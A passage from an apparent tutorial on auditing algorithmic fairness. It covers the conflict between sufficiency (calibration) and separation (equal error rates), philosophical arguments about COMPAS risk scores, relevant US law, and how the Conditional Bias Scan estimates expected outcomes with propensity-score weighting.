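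Multiplying the odds of every prediction in the comparison group by 7/13 would repair the calibration, turning 0.8 into 0.683 and 0.2 into 0.119. But the average prediction for people with the outcome would then be 0.57 in the comparison group and 0.68 in the protected group, so separation would fail again.

Multiplying the odds by 7/13 leaves them unchanged only in the exception for perfect prediction, where the odds are zero or infinite because nobody or everybody who received a given prediction has the outcome.

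The formula also works for yes-or-no decisions if "flagged" replaces the predicted value. The odds of the outcome among flagged people are the true positive rate (the share flagged among people with the outcome) divided by the false positive rate, times the base odds. Two groups with the same nonzero error rates but different base rates therefore have different positive predictive values. If a rule flags nobody who has the outcome, both groups' positive predictive values are zero, but *Classification* shows that their negative predictive values must differ.

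### What a well-fitted model does

The theorem shows that an imperfect model must fail at least one criterion when base rates differ, but not which one. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) studied models fit in the ordinary way, by minimizing average prediction error with no constraint relating to groups. In *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, they proved that as such a model approaches the best possible predictions, it approaches sufficiency and moves away from separation.

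The best possible prediction for a person is Pr(Y = 1 | X, A), the outcome rate among people in the same group with the same covariates. It satisfies sufficiency because, among the people in either group for whom this rate is p, a share p have the outcome. Liu and colleagues measure how far a model is from the best possible predictions by its excess loss. For squared error, this is the average squared difference between the model's predictions and the outcomes, minus the same average for the best possible predictions. The sufficiency gap is the average difference between the outcome rate at a given score in a person's own group and the rate at that score among everyone. For squared error, this gap is at most four times the square root of the excess loss.

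If the excess loss is 0.0001, for instance, the average gap is at most 0.04. The guarantee is weaker for small groups, and for a group that makes up 1 percent of the population the limit is 0.2, which would allow serious errors. The researchers also constructed cases in which no learning method does substantially better than ordinary fitting, so the square root is unavoidable in general.

Three things can contribute to the excess loss: too little data, a type of model too simple to capture the true pattern, and covariates that do not reveal a person's group even though the group is informative about the outcome. More data and a more flexible model can reduce the first two but not the third.

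For separation, the result is a lower limit on the separation gap, which is the average difference, among people with the same outcome, between a group's mean prediction and the overall mean prediction. Under the best possible predictions, this gap is at least the product of two numbers: the share of the variation in outcomes that the covariates and group leave unexplained, and the average distance between a group's base rate and the overall base rate. If 0.8 and 0.2 are the best possible predictions in the original two-value example, the two numbers are about 0.65 and 0.075, and their product, 0.049, equals the gap in that example. Only covariates that make the outcome more predictable would reduce this gap, so collecting more people's records would not help.

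Liu and colleagues tested this with logistic regression on a census-based dataset of 48,842 people, predicting who earned more than $50,000 a year from 14 attributes. As they added training examples, the sufficiency gap shrank, approaching zero for race, but the separation gap did not shrink. When they removed attributes, both the prediction error and the sufficiency gap grew. Even for a model fitted without the group variable, the confidence intervals of the calibration curves overlapped between men and women, and between racial groups, in every tenth of the score range. However, overlapping intervals are weak evidence of equal calibration, particularly when a group is small and its intervals are wide.

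### How the groups differ, and whether the model knows the group

The result of ordinary fitting therefore depends on whether the model can tell which group a person belongs to and on why the groups' data differ. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) worked out which criterion the best possible model satisfies in each of six situations, with and without access to group membership.

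In the first three situations, the covariates influence the outcome, as income might influence whether someone repays a loan:

- Covariate shift: the groups have different covariates, but people with the same covariates have the same chance of the outcome.
- Outcome shift: the groups have the same distribution of covariates, but people with the same covariates have different chances of the outcome, because of some unrecorded cause.
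- Complex causal shift: both differences are present.

In the other three, the outcome influences the covariates, as a disease causes symptoms:

- Label shift: the groups have different base rates, but people with the same outcome have the same distribution of covariates.
- Presentation shift: the base rates are equal, but the outcome shows itself differently in the two groups.
- Complex anticausal shift: both differences are present.

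The table gives Pfohl and colleagues' results. "Yes" means the best possible model is certain to satisfy the criterion, and "No" means only that it may fail to.

| Situation | Sufficiency, group unknown | Sufficiency, group known | Separation, group unknown | Separation, group known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Outcome shift | No | Yes | No | No |
| Complex causal shift | No | Yes | No | No |
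| Label shift | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Presentation shift | No | Yes | No | No |
| Complex anticausal shift | No | Yes | No | No |

The best possible model that uses the group as an input always satisfies sufficiency. Under covariate shift, the best model without the group does too, because the group adds no information about the outcome once the covariates are known. Otherwise, it may not. The earlier example with prior offences was a case of covariate shift.

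Only label shift guarantees separation. For example, a medical test might be positive for 80 percent of people with a disease and 20 percent of people without it, in both groups. If the disease rates are 0.50 and 0.35 and the groups are the same size, the numbers match the altered two-value example. A model that uses only the test result predicts best with the pooled disease rates, which are 680/910 (0.75) after a positive test and 170/1,090 (0.16) after a negative one. These predictions satisfy separation, as would any others based on the test alone, but they are too low for the protected group and too high for the comparison group. If the model also uses group membership, it can account for the different base rates, and its best prediction after a positive test becomes 0.80 for the protected group and 0.68 for the comparison group. It then satisfies sufficiency but violates separation,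 even though the test is equally accurate in both groups.

A model's inputs can also carry information about the group when the group itself isn't an input. If the covariates nearly determine the group, the best model without the group makes almost the same predictions as the best model with it, so it approximately satisfies sufficiency in all six situations. Pfohl and colleagues confirmed the expected patterns in simulations.

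They then fitted models to US census data, where nobody knows which of the six situations applies, and compared racial and ethnic groups. Models that predicted enrollment in public health insurance without using race or ethnicity showed evidence of violating sufficiency for nearly all groups. Models that predicted income showed such evidence only for people recorded as "Other". Adding race and ethnicity as inputs to the income model did not remove this violation, but fitting a separate model for each group did. The researchers suggest that the shared model fitted this group poorly because the data included too few of its members. In both tasks the calibration errors appeared small.

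All these results assume that the data represent the people the model will be used on. Suppose people with the outcome are twice as likely to enter the dataset as people without it. This doubles the odds of the outcome at every prediction in both groups, so a model that is best for the dataset will still satisfy sufficiency in the population, although its predictions will be too high. If the doubling happens in only one group, for example because the police record that group's offences more often, the model can satisfy sufficiency in the dataset but violate it in the population, and an auditor who has only the dataset cannot detect this.

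### Trading one criterion against the other

When base rates differ, an imperfect model cannot fully meet both criteria, so a developer might look for one that nearly meets each. Benger and Ligett asked which combinations of violations are possible for predictors based on a given set of covariates.

They use the measures of violation described earlier, which gave 0.082 for separation and zero for sufficiency in the original two-value example. Both are average differences, but the theory also allows other measures of how strongly the group is associated with the prediction for a given outcome, or with the outcome for a given prediction.

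A model at the other extreme gives everyone the overall base rate of 0.425. It satisfies separation but violates sufficiency by 0.075, the distance between each group's base rate and the overall rate. If we flip a fair coin for each person to choose between the informative model and this constant one, each violation is half its larger value, 0.041 for separation and 0.038 for sufficiency. Varying the proportions gives every point on the straight line between the two models' pairs of violations.

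The best combinations lie on or below this line. For each level of separation violation, Benger and Ligett take the smallest sufficiency violation that any predictor can achieve, and prove that the resulting curve is convex. If knowing the group doesn't help predict the outcome once the covariates are known, as in covariate shift, the curve never rises and eventually reaches zero. Because the curve is convex, the first small departure from full sufficiency reduces the separation violation at least as much as any later departure of the same size. Where the curve bends strongly, allowing a small calibration difference between groups can greatly reduce the separation violation.

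Neither axis of the curve measures accuracy, which can be a serious omission. The coin-flipping model achieves its compromise by giving half the people an uninformative prediction. Benger and Ligett prove that allowing a larger violation of separation never lowers the maximum information a predictor can convey about the outcome, so a stricter limit on the violation may reduce accuracy. They leave open how to compute the best predictors efficiently. For yes-or-no decisions based on calibrated scores, they later gave a method for finding the rule closest to separation among those that satisfy sufficiency. That rule often performs nearly as well as the most accurate rule that satisfies sufficiency.

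Both criteria can hold exactly in less trivial cases if the outcome has more than two values. In an example from Benger and Ligett, each person tosses a coin three times, and the coin lands heads with probability 1/2 in one group and 1/4 in the other. The outcome is one of the eight possible sequences, and the predictor reports only the number of heads. Separation holds because the sequence determines the number of heads. Sufficiency holds because, once the number of heads is known, every sequence with that number is equally likely in both groups. Yet the groups have different distributions of outcomes, and the predictor is imperfect, since it gives the same report for all three sequences with two heads. No such case exists when the outcome has only two values, as in predictions of whether someone will reoffend or default.

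### When no predictor can satisfy sufficiency

A "no" for sufficiency in the table of six situations leaves open whether some other predictor, less accurate than the best one, might still satisfy it. Benger and Ligett show that sometimes none can. They use mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another and is zero if the two are independent. Writing I(A; Y) for the mutual information between group and outcome, and I(A; P) for that between group and prediction, they derive

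sufficiency violation = separation violation + I(A; Y) − I(A; P).

A prediction computed from the covariates cannot contain more information about the group than the covariates do. If the covariates contain less information about the group than the outcome does, the right-hand side is always positive, and no predictor based on them satisfies sufficiency.

In the medical example, the disease carries about 0.0116 nats (units based on natural logarithms) of information about the group, and the test result carries about 0.0041. Every model that uses only the test therefore has a sufficiency violation of at least 0.0075 nats. In the extreme case, the covariates carry no information about the group. Predictions then have the same distribution in both groups, so sufficiency would require equal base rates.

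Removing the group from a model's inputs in the hope of making it fair can therefore make sufficiency impossible. If the other covariates largely reveal the group, removing it may change little. If they contain less information about the group than the outcome does, sufficiency is impossible. If they contain more but do not fully account for the link between group and outcome, sufficiency may or may not be possible.

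If a vendor supplies only a score, and the score contains less information about the group than the outcome does, a court or bank cannot achieve sufficiency by any conversion that uses the score alone. It would need to use the group or other information about each person. But Benger and Ligett prove that converting the score on its own never increases the separation violation.

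## Deciding which criterion to test

When base rates differ between groups, an imperfect model must fail at least one of the two criteria, so an auditor has to decide which failure would count as bias. That decision depends on what makes it wrong to treat members of two groups differently, so statistics can't settle it.

### The case for sufficiency

Suppose that, among people given a prediction of 0.8, the outcome occurs for 80% of one group and 60% of the other. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a judge who knows this has a clear incentive to treat two defendants with the same prediction differently because of their group. Sufficiency removes that incentive by requiring that the same prediction correspond to the same outcome rate in both groups.

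The philosopher Robert Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, starts from the two mistakes a court can make when it doesn't know who would be rearrested: detaining someone who would not have been, and releasing someone who would. The court's cut-off, the level of risk at which it detains people, depends on how bad it considers each mistake. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, give a simple version of the calculation. If preventing a crime does twice as much good as a detention does harm, the court should detain anyone whose risk is at least 50 percent.

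Long's next premise is that if mistakes are equally bad for both groups, the same cut-off should apply to both. Suppose a COMPAS score of 8 meant an 80 percent chance of rearrest for white defendants but only 60 percent for black defendants. A judge who detained everyone with an 8 would needlessly detain 20 percent of the white defendants with that score and 40 percent of the black defendants. The effect is the same as using accurate scores with a lower cut-off for black defendants, which would be hard to defend.

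The conclusion depends on the premise about harms. Long accepts that pretrial detention may do more harm to black defendants and their communities, which could justify a higher cut-off for them. But the justification would then be the harm, whatever the base rates were.

This kind of miscalibration occurs between men and women. In the Broward County data, Corbett-Davies and Goel found that fewer than 50 percent of women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60 percent of men. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5.

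The law professor Deborah Hellman objects in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that equal predictive accuracy concerns what people should believe, while fairness mostly concerns what they do. In one of her examples, a doctor recommends rabies shots for a baby after a bat gets into the house, despite thinking infection very unlikely, because untreated rabies is fatal. In another, a juror who is 75 percent sure that a man threw a punch should acquit him in a criminal trial but hold him liable in a civil one. Hellman adds that a test can be less accurate for one group in ways that favor that group, as when an exam gives high grades to too many unprepared men.

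Most of this doesn't undermine Long's argument. He agrees that a probability alone doesn't determine a decision, and he takes the cut-off as given. A failure of sufficiency at a particular prediction also has a direction, because among people given that prediction, the outcome is more common in one group than in the other. Hellman's objection is stronger against comparing the overall accuracy of yes-or-no decisions.

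Sufficiency is a weaker guarantee than it seems, because it can hold for one way of grouping people and fail for another. A given score may correspond to the same probability of the outcome for black and white defendants but to different probabilities for young and old ones.

### The case for separation

Separation starts from what people actually do. If two defendants both stay out of trouble, neither has given the court a reason to detain them. If members of one group nevertheless receive higher predictions, Kleinberg and colleagues observe, they "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores." The argument has three steps:

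1. Only the fact that someone would reoffend justifies detaining them.
2. People who would not reoffend are therefore alike in the respect that matters, whatever their group.
3. A procedure that exposes some of them to more detention because of how it scores their group distributes an unjustified harm unequally.

Long thinks this reasoning fits a different situation. Suppose an organizer knows that 50 men and 100 women are short enough for a caving trip, but has only 120 places. A fair lottery would give each of them the same 20 percent chance of exclusion. A court doesn't know which defendants would stay out of trouble, so it can't run such a lottery and has to act on risk instead.

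He illustrates the difference with a teacher who grades two discussion sections. In the first section, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In the second, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. The teacher gives 10 Bs in the first section, 2 of them wrongly, and 20 in the second, 4 of them wrongly, so 80 percent of the Bs are correct in both sections. But 10 percent of the papers that deserve an A receive a B in the first section, compared with 40 percent in the second.

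Filbert, a student in the second section, wrote an A-quality paper and got a B. He complains that being in that section made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long replies that the teacher used the same rubric for everyone, so Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in the other section. Long argues that Filbert therefore has no valid complaint about how the teacher treated his section, and that if no member has one, the unequal error rates are not unfair.

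The example satisfies only half of sufficiency, because an A is correct for 18 of 20 papers in the first section but only 6 of 10 in the second. Long's reasoning depends on whether Filbert's own paper would have received the same grade in either section, not on whether the example fully satisfies sufficiency.

### How the spread of risk affects error rates

Corbett-Davies and Goel explain why error rates can differ between groups even when a single accurate standard applies to everyone. Whether a court applies the same standard to everyone depends on how it treats people close to the cut-off. Error rates also include people far from the cut-off, so they depend on how many members of each group are at very low, medium or very high risk. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. It affects average predictions as well as yes-or-no decisions, so it affects balance as well as separation.

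In Broward County, 21 percent of black defendants and 12 percent of white defendants were rearrested for violent offences. Suppose a court detains defendants whose estimated risk of violent reoffending is above a cut-off, and 25 percent correctly weighs the costs of detention against those of crime. To equalize false positive rates at the lowest cost, the court would need cut-offs of 17 percent for white defendants and 31 percent for black defendants. It would then detain some white defendants who had a lower risk than some black defendants it released. If most victims belong to the same community as the offender, black communities would also suffer more violent crime.

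False positive rates can fall when predictions get worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel merged low-risk and high-risk black defendants into larger and larger sets and gave everyone in each set that set's average risk. The two groups' false positive rates became equal only when the predictions for black defendants were barely better than guessing. The rate can also fall without any change in who is in jail. If the police start arresting more black people for minor drug offences and courts release them all, the number of needless detentions stays the same while the number of people who don't reoffend grows.

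### People, coins and rooms

The philosopher Brian Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that separation can fail under a perfectly fair predictor even when base rates are equal. He imagines giving each person a random coin and then randomly assigning them to room A or room B. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. The predictor reads the label, reports that number and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. Hedden supposes that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply.

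| Room | Label on coin | People | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| A | 0.125 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| B | 0.6 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 0.4 | 10 | 4 | 6 |

Half the people in each room get heads. Among them, the average prediction is 0.6875 in room A and 0.52 in room B. Among people who get tails, the averages are 0.3125 and 0.48. The false positive rates are 30 and 40 percent, and the false negative rates are 10 and 40 percent. Separation fails on all four measures because room B has more coins that are hard to predict, even though the predictor ignores the rooms and uses the best possible evidence about each coin.

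Hedden checks eleven statistical criteria against an example of coin-flip predictions that he considers fair, and only calibration within groups holds. Even equal predictive values fail, because a prediction of heads is right 75 percent of the time in room A and 60 percent in room B. He concludes that none of the other ten is necessary for fairness. He also suggests that fairness may require only sufficiency, meaning equal outcome rates between groups at each score, and that full calibration also requires accuracy.

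He acknowledges that rooms differ from races, because nobody has oppressed people for their room and a room doesn't influence how a coin lands. He also thinks that real groups with equal base rates probably have fairly similar distributions of risk. But a single fair case that violates separation is enough to refute the claim that fairness always requires it.

This example depends largely on random assignment. If thousands of people received coins and rooms at random, the two rooms would have nearly the same mix of coins, and separation would nearly hold. A large and lasting gap between real groups therefore needs an explanation other than luck.

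Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarizes a reply to Hedden that she wrote with Eleonora Viganò, Christoph Heitz and Michele Loi. As their title indicates, they hold that morally distinct types of prediction call for different fairness constraints. One difference between coins and people is that a coin's label contains everything anyone could know about how it will land, while a defendant's prediction of 0.75 describes people with the same recorded attributes, and more information could separate the safer from the riskier.

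### What unequal error rates are evidence of

Hellman defends error-rate comparisons on more modest grounds. She imagines a medical test given to 100 Greens and 100 Blues.

| | Sick, tests positive | Healthy, tests positive | Sick, tests negative | Healthy, tests negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | 60 | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| Blues | 16 | 5 | 22 | 57 |

A positive result is correct about 75 percent of the time in both groups, and a negative result about 70 percent. But 59 percent of healthy Greens test positive, compared with 8 percent of healthy Blues, and 9 percent of sick Greens test negative, compared with 58 percent of sick Blues. If the same numbers described predictions of reoffending, the mistakes would mostly burden Greens and benefit Blues.

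Hellman compares the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate between groups, which she sees as an expression of a legal standard. The jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, which is why criminal courts demand so much evidence. A court that applied his ratio to white defendants and a harsher one to black defendants would be using two standards of proof.

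She then concedes that unequal ratios don't prove this. Blackstone's ratio applies to people with the same amount of evidence against them, whereas a group's error rates cover everyone in it. If the evidence indicates higher risk in one group, that group will have more false positives under the same standard.

She thinks unequal ratios still matter because they show how differences in base rates affect people. They give an auditor reason to check whether the outcome data are accurate and whether the model compounds an earlier injustice. For example, suppose that leaving school early predicts reoffending, and that many black defendants left early because their schools were bad. A model that uses education may be accurate, but it leads courts to detain these defendants longer because of past mistreatment.

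Corbett-Davies and Goel agree that past discrimination contributes to differences in reoffending. But they think it is misleading to call a model unfair for accurately identifying those differences, and they doubt that altering its predictions would lead to better policy. Hedden similarly prefers to change social conditions or the way institutions use predictions.

The opposing positions partly overlap. Hedden accepts that a failure of separation can be evidence of unfairness, and Long accepts that a high false positive rate can harm a community in ways that individual cases don't reveal. Hellman accepts that unequal error rates are not unfair in themselves. An auditor can therefore treat a failure of separation as a reason to investigate, but not as proof of bias.

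### How a calibrated score can be unfair

The earlier two-value example shows how little calibration guarantees. The model gave 0.8 to 250 members of the comparison group and 0.2 to the other 750. If it instead gave all of them 0.35, the group's base rate, and the protected group's predictions didn't change, the model would still be calibrated in both groups, because 35 percent of the people who receive 0.35 have the outcome.

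If the outcome is reoffending and a court detains everyone at 0.5 or above, it now detains nobody in the comparison group. It releases 250 people whose risk is 0.8, while detaining 500 members of the protected group with the same risk. If the outcome is repaying a loan and a bank lends at 0.5 or above, the harm falls on the comparison group instead. Nobody in that group gets a loan, not even the 200 people with a prediction of 0.8 who would have repaid.

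Sufficiency holds here partly because the two groups no longer share any predicted value. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a more realistic version in which the groups do share predicted values. A bank predicts default from an applicant's zip code alone, ignoring income and credit history. If black and white applicants from the same zip code default equally often, the score satisfies sufficiency. But if black applicants mostly live in areas with high default rates, the bank can reject nearly all of them, including many it would have approved if it had looked at their finances. This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to whole neighborhoods. An inexperienced developer could produce the same result by leaving out useful information.

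Long similarly concludes that calibration is necessary for fairness when the cut-offs are right, but that people can also complain if a procedure exposes them to more error than necessary.

An auditor can detect the averaging if the covariates identify the people it affects. Testing the 250 high-risk members of the comparison group separately would show an outcome rate of 0.8 against a prediction of 0.35. Testing separation is less informative because, among people with the outcome, the groups' average predictions already differed by 0.14 when the model used all its information. The averaging increases that gap to 0.33.

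### Whether a lack of calibration is always unfair

The political theorist Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, questions whether fairness requires calibration. He imagines 500 men and 500 women applying for a job. Past discrimination kept women from gaining experience, so only 20 of the women are qualified, compared with 180 of the men. A hiring committee judges each applicant correctly 90 percent of the time, regardless of sex.

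The committee approves 194 men, of whom 162 (84 percent) are qualified, and 66 women, of whom 18 (27 percent) are qualified, so sufficiency fails badly. Separation holds because both error rates are 10 percent for men and for women. Researchers often test employers for bias by sending applications that are identical except for a male or female name. This committee would pass such a test, and Lippert-Rasmussen thinks most people would consider it fair.

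He argues that three claims, each plausible alone, cannot all be true:

1. A lack of calibration is not an unfair bias in hiring.
2. Hiring and sentencing do not differ in this respect.
3. A lack of calibration is an unfair bias in sentencing.

He looks for a relevant difference between hiring and sentencing and finds none. It shouldn't matter whether a computer or a committee makes the judgment if both reach the same verdicts. The fact that punishment harms people while a job benefits them doesn't help either, since a court could describe a short sentence as a benefit. He tentatively gives up the third claim, at least where the lack of calibration reflects a difference in base rates. But he doesn't recommend that courts deliberately miscalibrate their scores, because courts also have to consider crime prevention and political legitimacy.

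Lippert-Rasmussen also uses Long's argument about Filbert against calibration. An unqualified man might complain that a larger share of approved women than of approved men are unqualified. But an unqualified woman has the same 10 percent chance of mistaken approval as he does, so he has no reason to wish he were one.

Both versions of the argument depend on whether a person would have fared better in a different group with everything else fixed. A procedure that ignores the group always passes this test, whether it satisfies sufficiency, separation or neither, so the test can't help an auditor choose between the two criteria. A gender-neutral score that overstates women's risk would pass, although a woman who stays in jail because of that score seems to have a good complaint. The result also depends on what else changes with the group. Lippert-Rasmussen notes that a black defendant who had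 been white would probably also have had a better education and lived in an area with less crime. He considers that comparison relevant to social justice but not to the fairness of the procedure.

### Fair equality of chances

A principle called fair equality of chances explains how each criterion could be the right one in different circumstances. It requires that people who are equally deserving have the same expected benefit, whatever socially important group they belong to. Write U for the benefit or harm a person receives and J for whatever justifies giving people different amounts of it. The principle is then

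E[U | J = j, A = 1] = E[U | J = j, A = 0] for every j.

"Deserving" has a broad meaning here. J could be need, effort, responsibility or anything else that a theory of justice treats as a reason for inequality, but the principle doesn't specify that theory.

Suppose a city gives cash to children to keep them in school. The benefit is the cash, so U is the city's decision. Giving the cash is justified if the child would otherwise drop out, so J is the outcome Y. The principle then requires children with the same outcome to have the same chance of receiving the cash whatever their group, which is separation.

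Deriving sufficiency requires swapping the roles of the decision and the outcome. Suppose a company lets amateurs drive racing cars, watches each person drive for ten hours, and then advises them whether it is safe to race. The benefit that matters is survival, so U is the outcome. On one view, people who race against advice have a weaker claim to safety than people who race after being advised to. The advice is then the justification J, and people who received the same advice should have the same chance of survival in every group. This argument requires an unusual moral theory, and it is hard to find an everyday case that leads to sufficiency so neatly.

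In many cases, such as Long's position on detention, the principle supports neither criterion. If a court may detain people because of the risk they pose on the available evidence, then J is that risk, and the principle requires only that equally risky defendants have the same chance of detention. A single cut-off on accurate predictions provides this. ProPublica's comparison of error rates makes sense if J is what the defendant later does. Much of the dispute over COMPAS is therefore about whether risk or later conduct justifies detention.

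### Choosing in practice

An auditor should first ask who uses the score. A judge, doctor or loan officer who reads it as a probability needs a given score to mean the same thing for everyone, so the auditor should test sufficiency first. Sufficiency matters most when the user doesn't know a person's group or isn't allowed to consider it, as Hellman recognizes. If a cut-off turns the score directly into a decision, the auditor should also compare the decisions' error rates between groups.

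A developer can sometimes give groups equal error rates at a shared cut-off with calibrated scores. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) derives conditions under which this is possible. The paper's method eliminated the differences in error rates for COMPAS while keeping the scores calibrated. In a lending example, it raised both the lender's profit and creditworthy people's chance of a loan, compared with leaving sensitive attributes out of the model.

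The people a score affects may have different interests from those who use it. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, argues that most definitions of fairness reflect what decision-makers want, such as profit, and recommends studying how automated decisions change people's welfare. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that a model's statistical properties are only loosely connected to what happens to people, so its harms depend on the organization using it. For example, testing for sufficiency or separation can't show whether a judge ignores the scores.

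Whether a high score brings help or a burden also matters. An auditor testing separation should look first at people without the outcome if a high score leads to detention, and at people with the outcome if it leads to assistance, because those people can be wrongly refused help. Long shows that equalizing false positive rates, a rule designed for burdens, can harm the group it was meant to protect when a high score brings help. If a program gave cash to defendants at high risk of rearrest, equalizing these rates would mean raising the cut-off for black defendants and refusing some of them money that white defendants at the same risk received.

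Both criteria use the recorded outcome, so neither can protect against biased arrest records. Corbett-Davies and Goel suggest using arrests for violent offences, which are probably less biased than arrests for minor ones.

The law rarely settles which criterion to test. In *Fair-Enough AI*, Bambauer and Zarsky find that policy frameworks for AI give little guidance on choosing between competing versions of fairness. In American employment law, a practice can be illegal if it has an unjustified adverse effect on a protected group, even if the employer didn't intend it. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high school diploma for promotion, because the requirement had little to do with the work and excluded many black employees.

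Auditors of hiring tools often use the "four-fifths rule," which compares the share of each group that an employer selects. *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* warns that the rule is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination and that it can miss harmful practices and flag acceptable ones. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools. These audits also compare selection rates or, for tools that give scores, the share of each group that scores above the median. Such comparisons test independence, so a tool could pass them and fail both sufficiency and separation.

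In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed sentencing courts to use risk tools that take sex into account, reasoning that this makes the tools more accurate. That reasoning supports sufficiency, since a tool that ignores sex can overstate women's risk. But the defendant had based his challenge on due process, and the court did not decide whether the practice violated equal protection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* explains that in American constitutional law, complaints about being treated worse than others mostly fall under equal protection, as would a claim based on either criterion.

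Equal protection forbids government agencies to act with a discriminatory purpose, so failing a test of either criterion would not by itself establish a violation. Courts are also suspicious of government decisions that explicitly use race, so a public agency that set separate cut-offs by race to equalize error rates would face a serious legal challenge. Hellman thinks the law leaves more room for using race inside a model to improve its accuracy, for example when unstable housing predicts reoffending for white defendants but not for black defendants.

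## Working out what to expect if there were no bias

An auditor knows the predicted probabilities and outcomes for members of the protected group, but needs something to compare them with. To test either criterion, the auditor estimates the expected value under no bias, which is what they would observe for each of these people if group membership made no difference.

### Observed and expected values

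Boxer and colleagues call the quantity being compared the event. Their method, Conditional Bias Scan (CBS), has four versions, which differ in the event and in what they hold fixed along with the covariates.

| Test | Event | Held fixed with the covariates |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency of probabilities | Outcome | Predicted probability |
| Sufficiency of decisions | Outcome | Decision |
| Separation of probabilities | Predicted probability | Outcome |
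| Separation of decisions | Decision | Outcome |

An expected value, like a predicted probability, can be judged only across many people. If 100 people each have an expected value of 0.3 and 30 have the outcome, the total matches what was expected and there is no difference to detect, even if the model predicted a probability of 0.6 for each of them. If 45 have the outcome, that is 15 more than expected, and the auditor can test whether chance explains the excess.

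The test can't distinguish bias from a mistake in the expected values. If the auditor should have expected 45 outcomes but estimated 30, the data will look the same as if the predictions were biased.

### Three sources of the expected value

The earlier example of prior offences shows how much the source matters. The protected group had 100 people with long records and 100 with none, and the comparison group had 50 and 150. In both groups, the outcome rate was 0.60 for people with long records and 0.20 for people with none. Suppose again that a model gives everyone a probability of 0.35.

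| Source of the expected value | Expected outcomes in the protected group | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own predictions | 200 × 0.35 = 70 | 80 |
| Comparison group's rate at the same prediction | 200 × 0.30 = 60 | 80 |
| Comparison group's rates at the same prediction and record | 100 × 0.60 + 100 × 0.20 = 80 | 80 |

Zhang and Neill's method, Bias Scan, uses the model's own predictions as the expected values. This tests calibration and needs no comparison group, but it also detects errors that both groups share. Here it would detect that 90 of the 150 people with long records had the outcome, when the model predicted 52.5. Zhang and Neill call this kind of error predictive bias and distinguish it from predictive fairness, which concerns differences between groups.

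For COMPAS, Zhang and Neill converted the scores to probabilities with a logistic regression. The converted scores predicted a reoffending rate of 0.60 for defendants with more than five prior offences, but the observed rate was 0.72. Adding prior offences to the regression changed the expected values, and the scan then identified other subgroups, such as men under 25. The AIF360 software library includes a version of Bias Scan that uses the average outcome as everyone's expected value if the user supplies no predictions. Such a scan finds subgroups with unusual outcome rates, which is not evidence about any model's errors.

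The second source is the comparison group's outcome rate at the same prediction. Using it tests sufficiency directly, so an error that both groups share does not affect the result. However, the two groups may differ in other ways, such as the length of their records.

This source is less reliable when the auditor has only decisions. Applying one cut-off to calibrated predictions can produce different outcome rates among the flagged members of each group, as in the earlier three-value example.

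CBS uses the third source, the rate among comparison-group members who also have the same covariates. It therefore tests conditional sufficiency or conditional separation.

### How CBS estimates the expected values

With one covariate and thousands of people, an auditor could read the comparison group's rate from a table. With several covariates, each cell of the table soon has too few people. Boxer and colleagues' version of the COMPAS data has 6,172 defendants. An audit for racial bias that matches them on sex, two age ranges, two levels of charge, three ranges of prior offences and ten scores has 240 cells, with an average of about 26 defendants from both groups combined. CBS fits statistical models instead:

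1. Using everyone in the data, fit a model of the probability that a person with given covariates belongs to the protected group, e = Pr(A = 1 | X). This probability is called the propensity score.
2. Give each member of the comparison group the weight e/(1 − e), which is the odds of belonging to the protected group for someone with those covariates.
3. Using only the comparison group and these weights, fit a model that predicts the event from the covariates and the prediction, decision or outcome held fixed.
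4. Apply this model to each member of the protected group. The result is that person's expected value.

The third step doesn't use the protected group's events, so a bias that affects only that group cannot change the model. Boxer and colleagues used logistic regression for both models. When testing the sufficiency of probabilities, they entered each prediction as its log-odds, because in a well-calibrated model the log-odds of the outcome should be close to the log-odds of the prediction. Before the third step, an auditor interested only in false positives removes everyone who had the outcome.

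Statisticians developed propensity scores to estimate the effects of treatments that were not assigned at random. Some researchers hesitate to use the method for racial comparisons because nobody can assign race. Li and Li (2022), in *Using propensity scores for racial disparities analysis*, argue that it is suitable for a descriptive comparison between groups whose covariates have been balanced. Unlike a causal conclusion, such a comparison doesn't require assuming that the data include every common cause of group membership and the outcome. It does require overlap, meaning that people with any given covariates could belong to either group. Any difference that CBS finds is therefore between similar people in the two groups, and their race or sex did not necessarily cause it.

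### A numerical case

In the prior-offences example, 100 of the 150 people with long records belong to the protected group, so their propensity score is 2/3 and their weight is (2/3)/(1/3) = 2. Of the 250 people with no prior offences, 100 belong to the protected group, so their propensity score is 0.4 and their weight is 0.4/0.6 = 2/3.

| Comparison group | People | Weight | Weighted people | Outcomes | Weighted outcomes |
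|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over five prior offences | 50 | 2 | 100 | 30 | 60 |
| No prior offences | 150 | 2/3 | 100 | 30 | 20 |
| Total | 200 | | 200 | 60 | 80 |

Weighting gives the comparison group the same mix of records as the protected group and raises its outcome rate from 0.30 to 0.40. This equals the protected group's rate, so there is no difference between the groups to detect.

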